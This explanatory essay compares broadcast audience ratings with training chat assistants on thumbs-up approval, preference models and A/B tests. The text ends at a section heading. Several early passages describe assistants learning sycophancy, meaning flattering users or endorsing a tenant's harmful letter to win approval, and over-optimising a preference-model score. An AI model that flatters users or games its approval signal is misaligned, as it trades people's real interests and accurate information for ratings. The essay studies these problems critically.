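# What the history of broadcast audience ratings shows about training chat assistants on user approval

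## How do ratings steer broadcasters, and how do user ratings steer assistants?

Audience ratings are estimates of how many people watch or listen to a television or radio programme. Research firms produce them by observing a sample of the population and sell them to broadcasters and advertisers. The practice developed with American commercial radio in the 1930s and moved to television in the 1940s and 1950s. Advertisers pay according to audience size, so a programme with low ratings tends to lose its place in the schedule.

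The makers of chat assistants such as ChatGPT also collect their audience's reactions. Users can press a thumb up or down under an answer or choose between two answers side by side, and the company can see who comes back the next day. Companies use this information partly to train the assistant and partly to decide which version to release, so user reactions help shape what the public gets next, as ratings do in broadcasting.

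### From the sample to the schedule

The broadcasting loop begins with a panel, a sample of homes or people whose viewing or listening a ratings firm records over time, with tools that have ranged from paper diaries to meters on the set. *Ratings and Audience Measurement* (Napoli, 2011) put the national panel of Nielsen, the dominant American firm, at 12,000 of the country's more than 100 million television homes. According to *Who's Really Watching?* (Slater-Robins, 2026), Nielsen now also collects data from more than 45 million households, but it keeps a panel of over 100,000 people because the larger data set shows what was on, not who was in the room.

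The firm works out two figures from these records. A rating is the estimated percentage of all homes or people in the market that had a given programme on. A share is the estimated percentage of those using television (or radio) at that moment that had it on. In a panel of 1,000 homes, for example, 600 might be using television at nine in the evening, and 150 of those might have the same drama on. The drama's rating would be 15 (150 out of 1,000) and its share would be 25 (150 out of 600).

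The rating is the share multiplied by the proportion of homes using television (25 × 0.6 = 15). Some sets are always off, so the share is always the larger number. The Christian Science Monitor's *What the numbers mean* (1985) put the normal winter peak in viewing at under 70 percent of television homes. *Understanding the Nielsen ratings* (Latterell, 2022) gives the record as the final episode of *M\*A\*S\*H* in 1983, which had a rating of 60.2 and a share of 77. Dividing the rating by the share shows that about 78 percent of homes had television on that night. Schedulers use share to compare a programme with its rivals in the same slot, but the rating is closer to what a network has to sell.

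Even the denominator is an estimate, because Nielsen has to work out how many homes of each kind there are. Rijo (2026) points out in *Nielsen sets August 31 for seven changes to US TV ratings currency* that revising that number changes the reported audience even if nobody has watched anything different.

Advertisers and broadcasters then base their deals on the result. The trade calls such a measure a "currency", which Digiday's *The upfront glossary, 2026 edition* (2026) defines as the basis for transactions between buyers and sellers of advertising. In the upfront, a yearly round of American deals, networks guarantee an audience months before the programmes air. Digiday's *WTF is the TV upfront?* explains that a network that falls short owes the advertiser extra advertising to make up the difference. Those extra adverts take up time that the network could have sold to somebody else.

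Very small changes in ratings are worth a lot of money. *Meet the Nielsens* (Jensen, 1999) gives the example of the comedy-drama *Ally McBeal*, which had a rating of 8.2 among adults aged 18 to 49 one week in November 1998. That rating represented 431 people in the panel, and four more or fewer would have changed it by a tenth of a point. One network executive told Jensen that losing a tenth of a point across the prime-time schedule for a year could cost a network as much as $50 million. Yet even a perfectly random sample the size of the panel (5,259 adults) has a margin of error of about seven tenths of a point either way on a single broadcast. Averaging over a year reduces this error, but not any bias in how the panel was chosen.

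The last step is the decision to renew or cancel. According to Macmillan's *Measuring Television Viewing*, a textbook account from the early 2010s, networks drop as many as nine in ten new programmes because they fail to reach the ratings they need or the viewers advertisers want, mostly people aged 18 to 49. The medical drama *Watson* ranked last among the scripted series of the American network CBS in the autumn of 2025, according to TVLine's *25+ Broadcast Shows Are Up For Renewal*, and TV Pulse Mag later listed it as cancelled. Networks weigh profit, which depends on costs as well as ratings, so a programme with low ratings can survive. *Murder in a Small Town* had the second-lowest rating on the Fox network, but TV Guide's *Bubble TV Shows 2026* still predicted that it would return because it costs Fox little to make.

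Ratings can also change a programme's content. *Who Knows Who's on Top?* (Davidson, 1954) describes how this happened to the comedian Red Buttons, whose CBS show was among Nielsen's top five in its first year and fell to 19th in its second. Another ratings service still ranked it third, but the sponsor was unimpressed, and Buttons had to give up his freewheeling style for situation comedy, over his objections. The rating kept falling. He returned to the old format, but the sponsor cancelled and CBS let him go. The network learned only afterwards that the show had climbed back to a tie for seventh.

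### From the thumb to the next model

An assistant starts as a language model that a company has pre-trained on a very large body of text. The company then trains it further to answer well. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model first learns from examples of good answers. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes answers to a prompt and each answer gets a score, called the reward signal. The company adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, which cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

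Nobody can read and score every answer that a model writes in training. Developers therefore often train a second model, a preference model, to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta did this for the artificial characters with whom people chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Paid annotators compared pairs of answers, and from their choices the preference model learned to give any answer a score. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the predicted chance that people choose A is

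1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

When the preference model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts that a rater is equally likely to prefer either one. A one-point lead means about a 73 percent chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a two-point lead means about 88 percent. Once trained, the model can score as many new answers as the developer likes, and the developer uses those scores as a reward signal to train the assistant.

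Before release, the company tests the new version. OpenAI says it uses sets of test questions, safety checks, trials by its own experts and, finally, an A/B test. In an A/B test, the company gives the new version to randomly chosen users and compares their behaviour with that of users who still have the old one. Meta typically gave each group a tenth of its traffic and spent a week measuring engagement, meaning how often and how much people used the product. One of its two measures, "breadth", is the average proportion of users who were active in each period of the test. It is calculated like a broadcast rating, by dividing the number of people who took part by the number who could have. But a programme's rating also depends on its time slot and the programmes around it. Broadcasters couldn't assign audiences at random, as an A/B test does with users so that the two groups should differ only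 in the model they get.

User reactions serve as a training signal, which changes the model, and as a release test, which only helps the company choose between existing versions.

OpenAI has used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in both training and testing. It added a reward signal based on them to a GPT-4o update in April 2025, which it withdrew within days, and it also counts them in its A/B tests. Companies such as Meta train preference models on annotators' choices between two answers, and OpenAI collects such choices from users in its release tests. Return visits are used mainly for testing. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it looks at whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that the product is useful. But this kind of behaviour can also influence training. Meta trained small models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation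 within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up, and used both predictions to pick answers for the next model to imitate.

A company that uses the same user ratings in training and in release tests is less likely to catch faults that training introduces. If the model has learned to get thumbs-ups in ways the company would not want, a release test that counts thumbs-ups will tend to show the fault as an improvement.

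Broadcasters have mostly used ratings like the release test, to choose among finished programmes. The reshaping of Red Buttons' show was closer to training, but people had to guess which changes would raise the ratings, and they guessed wrong.

### Stand-ins and over-optimisation

All these numbers stand in for something that is harder to measure, such as how useful an assistant is. A company can rely on them as long as they rise and fall with what it actually wants. Under pressure to raise the numbers, the two often stop moving together. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart and usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, if a school judges its teachers by exam marks, the marks track learning fairly well until teachers start to drill old exam papers. Marks can then rise without students learning any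 more than before.

The corresponding term in machine learning is over-optimisation, which means pushing a stand-in measure so far that it keeps rising while the thing it stands for stalls or falls. This happened with the twelfth version of Meta's chat model. A preference model trained on user conversations scored its answers higher than the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 65 percent for earlier successful versions. But in the A/B test, breadth rose only 0.05 percent, and "depth", the amount of use among those who used the product at all, fell by 2.9 percent. A second preference model, trained on Meta's internal conversations, had scored the new version higher only 43.7 percent of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model to a point where the first preference model's scores were unreliable, and they set a ceiling of 65 percent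 on that preference rate for later versions.

This was one release out of eight, and other changes may have contributed to the drop. Still, developers treat the problem as routine. In some of its experiments, *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tracks over-optimisation during training to decide when to update the stand-in.

Meta caught the fault because it could check the preference model against engagement. That check was enough for Meta because engagement was its goal, but engagement is only another proxy for how well the chat serves the user.

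### Attention, approval and benefit

A rating is a rough measure of attention. Davidson's article already included the complaint that Nielsen's meter counted a set playing to an empty room while the housewife worked elsewhere. In 2026 an executive at the measurement firm Comscore gave Slater-Robins nearly the same example, a television left running while its owner makes dinner. Later devices improve the count by asking viewers to log in, but even a perfect count would not measure what they thought of the programme. Napoli observes that audience appreciation has been marginal to ratings, and attempts to measure it alongside audience size have caught on in only a few countries.

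A thumbs-up records that a user saw an assistant's answer and signalled that they liked it, whereas a broadcast rating measures only attention. Return visits also measure attention, since people return out of habit as well as satisfaction.

Ratings don't measure benefit, meaning whether the person is better off for having watched or asked, for example better informed or better able to decide. Suppose a tenant shows an assistant an angry letter to the landlord, and the assistant calls it firm and fair. The tenant gives the reply a thumbs-up and sends the letter. The rating stays positive even if the tenant loses the flat because of the letter.

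That example shows sycophancy, in which an assistant flatters users or agrees with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Users often like it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict in their lives with an assistant. Participants rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the sycophantic model again, although its answers left them less inclined to be considerate towards others.

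Evidence from ordinary use points the same way but is less certain. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined feedback from users of Anthropic's assistant Claude. It found that users gave a thumbs-up at an above-average rate to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs or value judgments, or to lead them to act against their own values. The researchers measured the potential for harm, mostly without seeing what users did afterwards, and they acknowledge that some people may simply want to defer to an assistant. Even the most common type of severe case occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

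Approval is still useful. OpenAI observes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and most of the time a person who likes an answer has probably got some benefit from it. The danger is in the cases where people like an answer that doesn't benefit them, because a company that trains a model heavily on approval rewards it for finding those cases.

Broadcasters used audience ratings as a proxy to guide their programming for some ninety years, long enough to leave a record of the effects. Did programmes change when only the method of counting changed? How did stations inflate their numbers? Did chasing ratings make programmes more sensational, or do critics merely assume so? Would good programmes have done any better if the count had been perfect? Why did some corrections work and others fail? For assistants, it is unclear whose approval thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings express,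 what training on them has done so far, and which remedies have held up. It is also unclear how much the broadcast record can prove about assistants, since a network judges a few dozen programmes a year and a training run scores millions of answers.

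## How did the method of counting change what was broadcast?

A ratings firm has to decide whom to ask, how to ask them and how much listening or viewing counts. American firms have changed these rules many times since 1930, and the changes have raised or lowered reported audiences even when people's habits stayed the same. Changes that raised or lowered all programmes' reported audiences by about the same proportion affected what advertisers paid, but gave broadcasters little reason to replace one programme with another. Schedules were more likely to change when a new method favoured some programmes, stations or age groups over others.

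### Ratings by telephone

The market researcher Archibald Crossley started the first regular ratings service in March 1930, on behalf of national advertisers. Interviewers telephoned homes in 50 cities and asked what the household had listened to over the previous 24 hours (Beville, *Audience Ratings*, 1988).

Asking listeners the next day what they had heard favoured famous programmes. A listener would easily remember a heavyweight title fight but might forget a programme of light band music (Buzzard, *Chains of Gold*, 1990). Well-publicised shows also came to mind when people had not heard them (Ramsburg, *Radio's Rulers*, 2018). Crossley's service tried to reduce the problem by calling sooner, and in the early 1940s it cut the average gap between listening and interview to 75 minutes.

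By then Claude Hooper and his partner Montgomery Clark had built a rival service that did not depend on memory. From 1934 their interviewers telephoned people and asked, "Were you listening to the radio just now?" If the answer was yes, they asked for the programme, the station and the advertiser. The trade called this method the telephone coincidental. Magazine publishers, who competed with radio for advertising, paid for the first surveys because they believed Crossley's figures were too high.

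Hooper's ratings were about half the size of Crossley's. Buzzard explains that this was mainly because the two services divided by different totals. Crossley divided a programme's listeners by the homes that reported listening to something, which gives roughly what the trade now calls a share. Hooper divided by all radio homes, including those where nobody was listening or nobody answered. According to Ramsburg, the two services still ranked programmes almost identically, so a sponsor choosing between two comedians would have reached much the same decision with either set of figures. But Hooper's lower figures gave the magazine publishers a better argument against radio.

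Even firms that used the same method could get different results. Crossley's service switched to Hooper's technique in 1944, but Hooper's ratings were then about 20 percent higher on average. According to Beville, Hans Zeisel, a researcher at the advertising agency McCann-Erickson, traced the difference to three details. Hooper's interviewers let the telephone ring six times before recording that nobody was home, while Crossley's gave up after four. The two services also treated busy lines differently, and Crossley's mishandled listeners who could not name the programme they had on.

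Neither service could reach homes without telephones. Only 31 percent of American families had a telephone in the mid-1930s, and radio was spreading quickly among the rest. By the end of the decade, Crossley's random calls reached only a quarter of the poorest homes that a fair sample needed. He set quotas to include more of them, but quotas could only add poor homes that had a telephone. Both services also mostly missed farms and small towns, because they called in cities that all the networks reached. A programme with a large following on farms could therefore look unpopular. It is hard to say how many such programmes the networks dropped or never made, because nobody had a national count to compare with.

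### What a bigger sample can fix

Suppose that every home had a telephone and everyone answered truthfully. The ratings would still contain sampling error, because a different random set of homes would give a slightly different answer. By 1939 Hooper's staff were making 1,200 calls for each half-hour of programmes, according to Ramsburg. If 120 of those homes have a programme on, its rating is 10. The usual margin of error, which covers the true figure in about 95 random samples out of 100, is

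1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where *p* is the rating as a proportion and *n* is the number of homes. With *p* = 0.10 and *n* = 1,200, the margin is 0.017, or 1.7 points. The true rating could easily be anywhere from 8.3 to 11.7.

If a rival programme in the same slot scores 11, nobody can tell from this sample which has the larger audience. The margin of error on the difference between the two ratings is about 2.6 points, which is wider than the margin on either rating because chance can push one up and the other down.

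Broadcasters nevertheless wrote contracts around such numbers. In 1946, when network programmes went out live, the singer Bing Crosby got permission to record his show in advance. In return he agreed to go back to live broadcasting if his Hooper rating fell below 12. Beville reports that the show opened at 24, then dropped to 18.3, 15.1 and 12.2, and that Crosby avoided going back only by hastily booking bigger guest stars. On 1,200 calls, the margin of error around 12.2 is about 1.9 points. The fall from 24 was far too large to be chance, but chance could have decided whether the last rating came out above or below 12.

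A larger sample reduces this kind of error, though slowly. A firm has to question four times as many homes to halve the margin.

Refusals are a different problem. Suppose that half the homes a firm approaches refuse to take part. Among those who agree, 12 percent watch a certain programme, and among those who refuse, 8 percent do. The true rating is 10, but the firm will get about 12. The size of the error is

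proportion refusing × (rating among participants − rating among refusers),

which here is 0.5 × (12 − 8) = 2 points. The number of homes in the sample does not appear in this formula. With 1,200 participating homes, the firm would report 12 with a margin of 1.8 points. With 120,000 it would report 12 with a margin of 0.2, and would be more confident of the same wrong answer.

Faulty memory distorts ratings in the same way. Suppose two programmes each have a true rating of 10. One is famous, so 5 percent of its listeners forget it and 2 percent of everybody else wrongly claim to have heard it. Its measured rating is 9.5 + 1.8 = 11.3. The other is obscure, so 30 percent of its listeners forget it and nobody wrongly claims to have heard it. Its measured rating is 7. More interviews would produce the same two figures, and a sponsor would drop the obscure programme even though it had just as many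 listeners.

In 1936, the magazine *Literary Digest* ran an enormous poll and predicted the wrong winner of the presidential election. Buzzard credits that failure with drawing national attention to sampling. Broadcast ratings firms still had trouble getting people to take part. For his first national study, in early 1948, Hooper mailed 4,800 listening diaries and got about 2,000 back.

### From sets to people

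Arthur Nielsen launched a radio ratings service in 1942 using the Audimeter, a device attached to the radio that recorded on film when the set was on and which station it was tuned to. Listeners no longer needed a telephone, or had to remember what they had heard, to be counted. By 1949 Nielsen's panel covered areas containing 97 percent of American homes, so farms and poorer households entered the regular national ratings.

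Crossley and Hooper both tried meters but gave them up because a radio can be on with no one listening. People who agreed to have a recorder on their radio might also have differed from other listeners, or might have listened differently once they had one. Nielsen kept the same homes for a long time, so any oddity in the panel affected the ratings week after week.

The move to Nielsen's panel came just as television was spreading, so it mattered a great deal which homes were counted. Hooper's national radio ratings came from 36 cities, and 34 of those had a television station by the late 1940s, when much of the country had none. Big-city homes with telephones were also the most likely to own a television. His figures therefore exaggerated radio's national decline. Hooper said that the number of sponsored network radio programmes had dropped by 40 percent in three years. The count can't explain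 all of that drop, because television really was taking radio's audience and sponsors could see where it was going. Hooper sold his national services to Nielsen in 1950.

To find out who was watching or listening, firms used diaries, in which people wrote down the programme or station, the time and who was present. Diaries can record the audience's ages and sexes, which a meter on the set can't, but unlike a meter they rely on memory. People who fill in several days at once tend to put down what they usually watch and are likely to forget a few minutes of an unfamiliar channel.

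Age mattered more as manufacturers moved from marketing one product to everybody toward designing products for particular groups, a shift Buzzard places in the 1950s. A household rating was a poor guide for these advertisers because a home counted once whether it held a retired couple or two parents and three teenagers. With figures by age, an advertiser could pay only for the people it wanted.

The best-known result is what the trade calls the "rural purge" of 1970 and 1971, when CBS cancelled *The Beverly Hillbillies*, *Green Acres*, *Mayberry R.F.D.*, *Hee Haw* and other shows whose audiences were older and more rural than advertisers wanted. *Mayberry R.F.D.* and *Hee Haw* were still among the twenty most popular programmes by household rating. CBS turned to comedies set in cities, such as *The Mary Tyler Moore Show* and *All in the Family*.

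CBS cancelled its country shows after it and its advertisers began to give more weight to audience figures by age. Those figures had been available for years, so the cancellations were not, contrary to trade lore, the result of a new way of counting. CBS also had to cancel something, because a federal rule reduced the networks' evening hours from the autumn of 1971. The age figures help to explain which shows it chose. They aren't evidence that CBS gave up large audiences in the long run, since *All in the Family* soon led the household ratings too.

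### Buttons and children

The people meter combined the set meter with a button for each member of the household to press when they started or stopped watching, which recorded who was there. Beville traces its arrival in the United States to competition. Nielsen dominated network television ratings until 1983, when the British firm AGB proposed a people-meter service with larger samples and lower costs. Nielsen began testing its own, and by September 1987 both firms were running national services. The networks were unhappy with several aspects of these services.

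Reported audiences for the big networks fell after the change, especially for children's programmes. In many homes one adult had kept the diary for the whole family, and may have written down the network cartoons the children usually watched but left out the cable channels they also flicked through. That would have made the old numbers too high. But small children are bad at pressing the buttons that replaced the diary, and adults get tired of pressing them, so the new numbers may have been too low. We therefore cannot tell from the size of the drop how many children were watching.

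The immediate consequences were financial, because the new meter recorded smaller audiences than networks had promised advertisers. Whether it changed programmes is harder to establish. NBC replaced its Saturday morning cartoons in 1992 with news and comedies aimed at teenagers, and lower ratings for children made that easier to justify. But cable channels and video recorders were also taking young viewers away by then, so the meter may have hastened a decision that NBC would have made anyway.

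### The portable meter and radio

Radio kept the diary for longer. In 2007 Arbitron, then the main American radio ratings firm, began replacing it in large cities with the portable people meter, a device that panel members carry. The meter detects inaudible codes that stations add to their broadcasts. It records a station playing in a shop or a taxi, which few people would write in a diary, but also stations that the wearer is not listening to.

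The new figures showed people listening to more stations for shorter periods. That hurt stations with small, devoted audiences, who had tended to record long unbroken stretches of listening in their diaries. Many stations serving Black and Hispanic listeners lost a large part of their ratings. Their owners blamed the panels, which they said had too few young Black and Hispanic members and too few homes with only mobile phones.

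The attorneys general of New York and New Jersey sued Arbitron in October 2008, alleging that it had misled customers about how well its panels represented minority listeners. Arbitron settled both cases in January 2009 and promised to improve its recruiting, including among mobile-only homes. Neither case went to trial, so no court decided how much of the loss came from poor panels and how much from the end of exaggerated diary entries. Station owners had reason to fear both, because losing inflated ratings can close a station as easily as being undercounted by the new panel.

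Programmers also blamed the meter for the decline of smooth jazz, which stations in New York and Chicago dropped in 2008 and 2009, but it was at most one of several causes. The format's listeners were getting older, and a recession had cut advertising. The meter could have contributed, because people who left the music on all day at work may have recorded more of it in diaries than the meter detected, and some engineers suspected that quiet music made the codes harder to pick up.

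The timing of advertisements gives firmer evidence. Media Confidential (2025) reports that, since the portable meter arrived, most American music and talk stations have run two advertising breaks an hour, at around 15 and 45 minutes past. They did this to suit the rule for counting listeners, which used to credit a station with a quarter-hour only if a person heard it for a total of at least five minutes in that time (Barrett Media, *The Fastest Three Minutes in Radio*, 2025).

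A station gets credit for a quarter-hour when a listener stays for at least five minutes of it. If someone tunes in at 6 minutes past the hour and leaves when the adverts start, a break at 12 past gives the station six minutes of listening and the credit. A break at 10 past gives it only four minutes and no credit. A break that straddles two quarter-hours takes some time from each, which leaves enough music or talk in both for listeners to reach five minutes. Stations across the country timed their breaks this way because of the ratings threshold, although listeners had not asked for it.

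### The changes of 2025 and 2026

Nielsen, which had since bought Arbitron, lowered the threshold to three minutes in January 2025, but only in markets where it uses portable meters rather than diaries. According to Westwood One's *Nielsen Spring 2025 Total U.S. AM/FM Radio Audiences Up +6%*, 23 percent of the listening occasions the meters recorded had lasted three or four minutes and so had earned no credit before. Westwood One sells radio advertising and welcomed the result.

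Average audiences in these markets were 14 percent higher in 2025 than in 2024, Radio Ink's *3MQ at One* reports, and the number of people a station reached in a day rose by about 7 percent. Most of this increase came from the change in how listening was counted. RAMP's *Moneyball* reports that Nielsen had expected a 20 percent rise in the first month, but the rise was again 14 percent. Jon Miller of Nielsen attributed the shortfall to a yearly decline of 8 to 9 percent in listening to radio and other traditional media. If that estimate is right, audiences would have fallen under the old rule, and the new rule raised the count by about a quarter (1.14 ÷ 0.915 ≈ 1.25), hiding the loss. Barrett Media's *Looking at New Nielsen Data After the Debut of the 3-Minute Rule* complains that the way Nielsen presented the gain masked radio's long decline.

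The three-minute rule did little to change which stations ranked highest. Audience gains ranged from 13 to 15 percent across age and ethnic groups, and Westwood One found that the shares of different formats barely changed. So far, stations have more audience to sell but not much reason to change what they play. Media Confidential's article predicts that they will move to shorter and more frequent advertising breaks, now that a listener needs to stay for only three minutes to be counted.

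Nielsen plans to lower the listening requirement again, to one minute, in April 2027, which it says will better reflect how people listen now (TALKERS, *Nielsen*, 2026). It expects the change to add about 20 percent to the advertising audiences it can measure (Coats, *After 3-Minute Lift, Nielsen Moves PPM to One Minute*, 2026). The panels behind these numbers still have problems. In September 2026, the industry's auditing body withdrew its approval of the portable meter in four cities (Coats, *Nielsen PPM Accreditation Revoked in Four Major Markets*, 2026).

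Television went through a larger change in the autumn of 2025, when most of the industry moved to ratings that combine Nielsen's panel with data from cable boxes, satellite boxes and smart TVs. The panel has 42,000 homes, according to Nielsen (2025), and the additional data come from 75 million devices in 45 million households. If those households were a random sample, the margin of error around a rating of 10 would be less than a hundredth of a point.

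These homes, however, are the ones that happen to have equipment from the companies that supply Nielsen with data, so they are not a random sample. Nielsen also has to use a statistical model to estimate who is watching in them. A problem at a single supplier can now affect the data from millions of homes at once. Nielsen raised its audience figure for the February 2026 Super Bowl from 124.9 million to 125.6 million after one supplier failed to collect its data properly that day, according to *Nielsen revises Super Bowl LX final rating to 125.6 million viewers*.

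Sport has done well under the new system. In 2025 Nielsen also extended its count of viewing in bars, hotels and other places outside the home to the whole country, which helps sport more than other programmes, according to Front Office Sports' *The Future of TV Ratings Is Here*. The National Football League's average audience rose by 10 percent that season, to 18.7 million a game. The league's own article, *NFL sees second-highest regular season average viewership since 1988 at 18.7M*, attributes part of the increase to the new counting. League officials insisted that the rise was bigger than the new method could explain, as Front Office Sports' *NFL Ratings Are Up Big* (2025) reports. They may be right, but the two seasons were counted differently, so comparing their averages can't show how much viewing actually rose.

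Many cable channels say the same system has hurt them. The Video Advertising Bureau, a trade group for television companies, found that ratings for 158 networks among people aged 25 to 54 fell by an average of 18 percent in 2025, or 30 percent excluding news and sport. The Current's *TV networks see historic ratings drops under Nielsen Big Data + Panel* (2025) also reports that cable ratings from two competing firms were 67 percent higher than Nielsen's and within 2 percent of each other. Nielsen called the analysis "seriously flawed and manipulated" and said the bureau had pulled the data incorrectly.

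The bureau's members want higher ratings, and cable channels were losing viewers before the method changed. Agreement between the two competitors doesn't prove the complaint either, since both may make the same errors. But part of the complaint looks sound. The bureau's president said that Nielsen's ratings included too many people over 55. In August 2026 Nielsen announced a correction to the model that assigns ages to homes in the large data set, so that it would no longer skew artificially toward older residents. The president had blamed the panel, so he seems to have been right about the excess of older viewers but wrong about at least part of its cause.

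In disputes like this, a ratings firm faces pressure from both sides. Webster, Phalen and Lichty argue in *Ratings Analysis* that a company selling the same report to clients with opposing interests has good reason to be objective. That reason is weaker when the clients have few alternatives, and Nielsen has 80 to 90 percent of the national market, according to The Current. If advertisers accept Nielsen's figures, they will move money from small entertainment channels to live sport, whether or not viewers have made the same shift.

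The August changes also addressed the old problem with buttons by making more use of wristbands that pick up the sound of programmes. Panel members who wear them do not have to log in. This should give Nielsen a better count of people watching together, though it does not address the problem of people refusing to join the panel.

Another change to Nielsen's method, in February 2026, appeared to reverse the rise of streaming. Coffee (2026) reports in *Delayed Nielsen Data Will Show Traditional TV Back on Top (for Now)* that streaming fell from 47 percent of television viewing in January to 41.9 percent in February, while broadcast and cable together rose from 42.7 to 47.4 percent. Nielsen had begun to use an outside survey, instead of its own volunteer panels, to estimate what kinds of people live in American homes and what equipment they have. But the Winter Olympics and the Super Bowl also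 drew people to broadcast television that month.

These monthly figures do not set the price of most television advertising, though buyers look at them. Streaming companies wanted to know how much of their loss was real, and Nielsen delayed the report by a week after some of them asked for more information. Hernan Lopez, who runs a media consultancy, told Coffee that the question was what the new method would have shown a year earlier. Recalculating the old months would separate the effect of the survey from the effect of the Olympics.

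## How did broadcasters game the ratings?

Broadcasters also found ways to raise their own ratings. They saved their best programmes for the weeks when the ratings firms were measuring, exploited the rules for counting, and bought equipment that made their signals easier for meters to detect. At least one man tried to pay panel households to watch. Some of these tactics changed the ratings without changing what went on the air.

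### The timing of measurement

By mid-1984, only 11 American cities had meters that produced daily local television ratings, according to Beville. A few other cities got six to eight diary surveys a year. Stations in the rest of the country's 200 or more local markets had to rely on the sweeps, four-week periods in November, February, May and July when Nielsen and Arbitron sent out diaries nationwide.

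Stations used each set of results to price their advertising for months, so high ratings during four weeks in November could raise a station's revenue all winter. American television stations sold about $9.1 billion of local and national advertising in 1983, excluding the networks' own sales.

The national networks got ratings all year and gained little directly from a good sweep. But they needed to please their affiliates, the local stations that carried their programmes, and affiliates wanted strong programmes while viewers were filling in the diaries. The networks therefore scheduled miniseries, specials and some of their best films for the sweeps. Affiliates ran provocative series of reports in their local news and advertised more heavily. The trade called these practices "hyping" or "hypoing".

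Radio stations could not change their programmes as much, because most of them broadcast one kind of music or talk all day. Instead, they gave away cars, cash and holidays, and booked recording stars as guests.

Some stations also reminded listeners on the air to fill in their diaries, or ran surveys of their own, with large prizes, in the same week. Beville warns that this could make a station's listeners more likely than other people to send their diaries back. Suppose that 10 percent of people listen to a station, and that half of those who receive a diary return it, which was about the usual rate. If the station's appeals raise the return rate among its own listeners to 60 percent, their proportion of the returned diaries will be

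(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.50) = 0.118.

The station's measured audience rises from 10 percent to 11.8 percent without a single new listener.

In July 1965 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, issued guidelines on hyping, which it defined as "activities calculated to distort or inflate" survey data, such as contests or unusual programmes designed to increase audiences only during the survey. The guidelines dealt with the claims broadcasters made from their ratings, so a station could still schedule whatever it liked. The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses stations, had said in 1963 that it would normally pass complaints about the use of ratings to the FTC. Beville writes that both agencies had lost interest by the 1980s.

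Some people suggested keeping the survey dates secret, but the firms had to make too many preparations to hide them. In 1976 a committee of the Advertising Research Foundation devised a way to correct the ratings afterwards. For every evening half-hour, it compared each network's national rating during a sweep with its rating in the weeks before, which was set at 100. A buyer who saw an index of 120 for a Sunday slot could divide an affiliate's sweep rating of 18 by 1.2 and treat it as 15. Reports of the index stopped in 1979 after a survey found that advertising agencies were not using them.

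Beville was fairly relaxed about hyping because he thought buyers knew about it and discounted the ratings. But he had spent his career as a researcher and executive at NBC, and the agencies' neglect of the index suggests that they discounted roughly at best. Rival stations' efforts may have largely cancelled each other out, though a station that stopped while its competitors carried on would have had poor figures for months.

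Hyping certainly changed when viewers got the best films and the most expensive dramas. Beville concedes there was some basis for the charge that it also made local news more lurid. Researchers have since tested that charge by comparing sweeps with ordinary weeks.

### The rules of counting

Under radio's five-minute rule, a station earned credit for a quarter-hour if someone listened for at least five minutes of it, and stations timed their advertising breaks to fit. Someone who listened from 10:02 to 10:12 earned the station one credit, while someone who listened from 10:10 to 10:20 earned it two, because five minutes fell on each side of 10:15. Presenters therefore had a reason to promise a popular song or a prize just after the break, to keep people listening into the next quarter-hour.

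Stations did this openly, and it changed the order of items within the hour more than the choice of music. Advertisers had some reason to complain, because a listener who switched off as soon as the adverts began could still count towards the audience for that quarter-hour.

Television networks left bad nights out of their averages by misspelling programme titles, because Nielsen's automated system treats a programme with a misspelled title as a different programme. In the week of 5 June 2017, NBC submitted all five editions of *NBC Nightly News* as "NBC-Nitely-News". No network had done this to an evening newscast for a whole week since Nielsen's records began in 1991, according to TheWrap's *Why 'NBC Nightly News' Was Retitled Last Week*.

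NBC was in a close race with ABC for the largest audience of the season, and leaving out that week cut ABC's lead from 33,000 viewers to 12,000. NBC had also won 96 of the previous 97 weeks among viewers aged 25 to 54. Its only loss came in the same week of 2016. In both 2016 and 2017, the two networks showed championship games in the evenings that week.

ABC's publicists complained to reporters that three of the five newscasts had aired at their full coverage of 93 percent. NBC replied that, because of the games, the three big networks' newscasts would all have been rated on the same day only once that week. That is a reasonable point about comparisons, but it doesn't explain why NBC removed nights when its own newscast had aired normally. Networks usually retitle a newscast because a holiday or a game on their own channel has disrupted it.

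NBC broke no Nielsen rule. It had retitled its newscast 14 times since the previous autumn, according to a *Wall Street Journal* count cited by Awful Announcing, which reports that ABC and CBS also used the trick that season. CBS misspelled the title of its evening news every Friday from the start of June to 24 July 2020, Adweek reports. Friday is usually the weakest night, so leaving it out raises the average. For example, a newscast with 5 million viewers a night from Monday to Thursday and 4.5 million on Friday would average 4.9 million with Friday and 5 million without it.

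Advertisers lost nothing, because their deals with the networks still included the retitled broadcasts. The networks could publicise a higher average without changing the newscasts.

In India, some broadcasters try to put their channel on the "landing page", the screen that opens when a viewer switches on a set-top box. Every viewer then starts on that channel, even one who is about to change it. Times Now, an English-language news channel, said in 2022 that landing pages could explain a rise in its ratings that investigators had questioned. *Republic TV vs Times Now* (Sodhi, 2022) reports that the channel's executives called landing pages "the major marketing boost" and denied that the rise was abnormal.

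Some people who land on a channel will stay and watch it, so part of the gain may be a real audience. The rest comes from the channel's position and gives the broadcaster no reason to improve its programmes. A rating alone can't separate the two, though minute-by-minute records would show how many sets switched away almost at once.

### The device

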